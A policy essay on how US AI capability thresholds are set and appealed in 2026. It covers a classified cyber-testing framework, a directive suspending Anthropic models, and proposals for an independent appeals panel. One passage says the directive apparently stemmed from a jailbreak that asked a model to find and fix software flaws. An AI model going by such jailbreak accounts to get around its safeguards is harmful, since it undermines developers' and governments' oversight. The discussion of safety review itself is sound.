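The US government has its own capability threshold, but the public can't read it. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 told the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for testing what AI models can do in cyber operations, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, according to IAPS, a think tank.

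The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* says that participation is voluntary and that the order does not authorise licensing. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, give the government early access, but the order sets no deadline for the government's answer. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that developers have limited ability to challenge the result because the record is classified and the standard is undefined.

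The White House said on August 3 that the framework was final. It disclosed neither the document nor the measures it would use in testing, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Large developers have read the rules, but developers of open-source models were largely left out, as Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but officials then declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

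The government has decent reasons to keep the tests secret. A published test of hacking skill could show attackers what the government fears most, and developers could train their models to score well, or badly, on it. These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework. The government could publish who decides, how long a decision takes and how a developer can object, and still keep the test questions secret. It already publishes rules like these for classified information.

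Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could also compel a company. On June 12, it directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch the models off for every customer to comply.

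The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the cause was a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some software and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which Anthropic argued other public models could also find. The company said that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, nearly all new releases would halt.

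That account comes from an interested party, and the government has not published its own. Officials may have had evidence that they didn't share. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the Commerce Department ended the directive on June 30. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the department had overestimated the danger at first or Anthropic had reduced a real danger.

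The legal basis is also uncertain. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends such letters to exporters of computer chips, but had never used one so broadly. An essay for the Harvard Law Review calls the export regulations a strained fit, partly because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have covered model weights. If the 2018 act was the basis, the decision would have been hard to challenge in court, because Congress exempted decisions under the act from the statute usually used to contest agency action.

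The directive also changed what "voluntary" meant for other companies. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. It objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). A wide release had to wait for the administration's approval, which was reported on July 8. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank, which opposes the administration on many issues, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate but objects that nobody can check whether it was.

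### Who could hear an appeal

| | Classified document | Anthropic's determination | Federal limit on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask for a second look | Staff with access; any member of the public | The trust | The developer, informally |
| Deadline for a first answer | 120 days for staff, a year for the public | 30 days for an outside reviewer's comments | None published |
| Who has the last word | ISCAP, unless the President reverses it | Anthropic's executives, or the board and trust in some cases | The administration, unless a court intervenes |
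| Can the public read the rule? | Sometimes | Yes, with some details missing | No |

People could have good reasons to appeal a model's danger rating as too high or too low. A biologist whose work a filter keeps blocking might argue that a company has overrated its model's danger, while an employee or outside reviewer might argue that it has underrated another's. At present, the biologist can complain to customer support, and the reviewer can publish a critical report.

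Several proposals would move these decisions away from the companies. Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and which cases are good enough. Rosen and Covino propose federal accreditation for independent auditors, with legal authority and at least $84 million a year for the government's testing centre. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026.

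If one body wrote the rules for every company, it would solve some problems that better drafting by each company can't. With a single biological threshold, a model that scored 27% on the virology test could no longer cause concern under Anthropic's cutoff but pass under OpenAI's. Outsiders could compare ratings across companies, and no company would write the rule that determines its own costs.

A single writer of capability thresholds can make a mistake that everyone copies, just as a bad entry in a classification guide spreads through thousands of documents. If the writer is a government, it may keep its criteria secret or use them against companies it dislikes. The events of 2026 make both worries credible. When companies write separate frameworks, one company can at least notice a danger that another has left out, as OpenAI did with hacking.

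In classification, one order sets the harm standard for the whole government, agencies write the detailed guides, and a panel drawn from several agencies hears appeals. For AI, a public body could similarly define the thresholds and baselines, while companies and auditors continue to design the tests, which change too quickly for a regulator to fix in advance. A separate panel, whose members could see the redacted evidence, would hear disputes about individual models. The panel should be separate because a body that has just written a threshold will have trouble noticing that it is unclear.

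Such a panel would have far fewer cases than ISCAP. If five companies each made 18 determinations a year and people contested one in ten, the panel would hear nine appeals a year, fewer than ISCAP decided in fiscal 2024. But it would have to rule much faster. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with a newer version in about two months, so a ruling that took a year would concern a model that few people still used.

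The panel would also need a rule for the time before it decides. Reagan's order on classification sensibly requires information to be protected for up to 30 days while an official resolves doubt about whether to classify it. An AI company would similarly keep its safeguards in place while someone argued that a rating was too high. If a qualified reviewer argued that a rating was too low, the company would add safeguards for the same 30 days. Both cases need a firm limit, because without one a temporary precaution could last as long as appeals wait in ISCAP's backlog.
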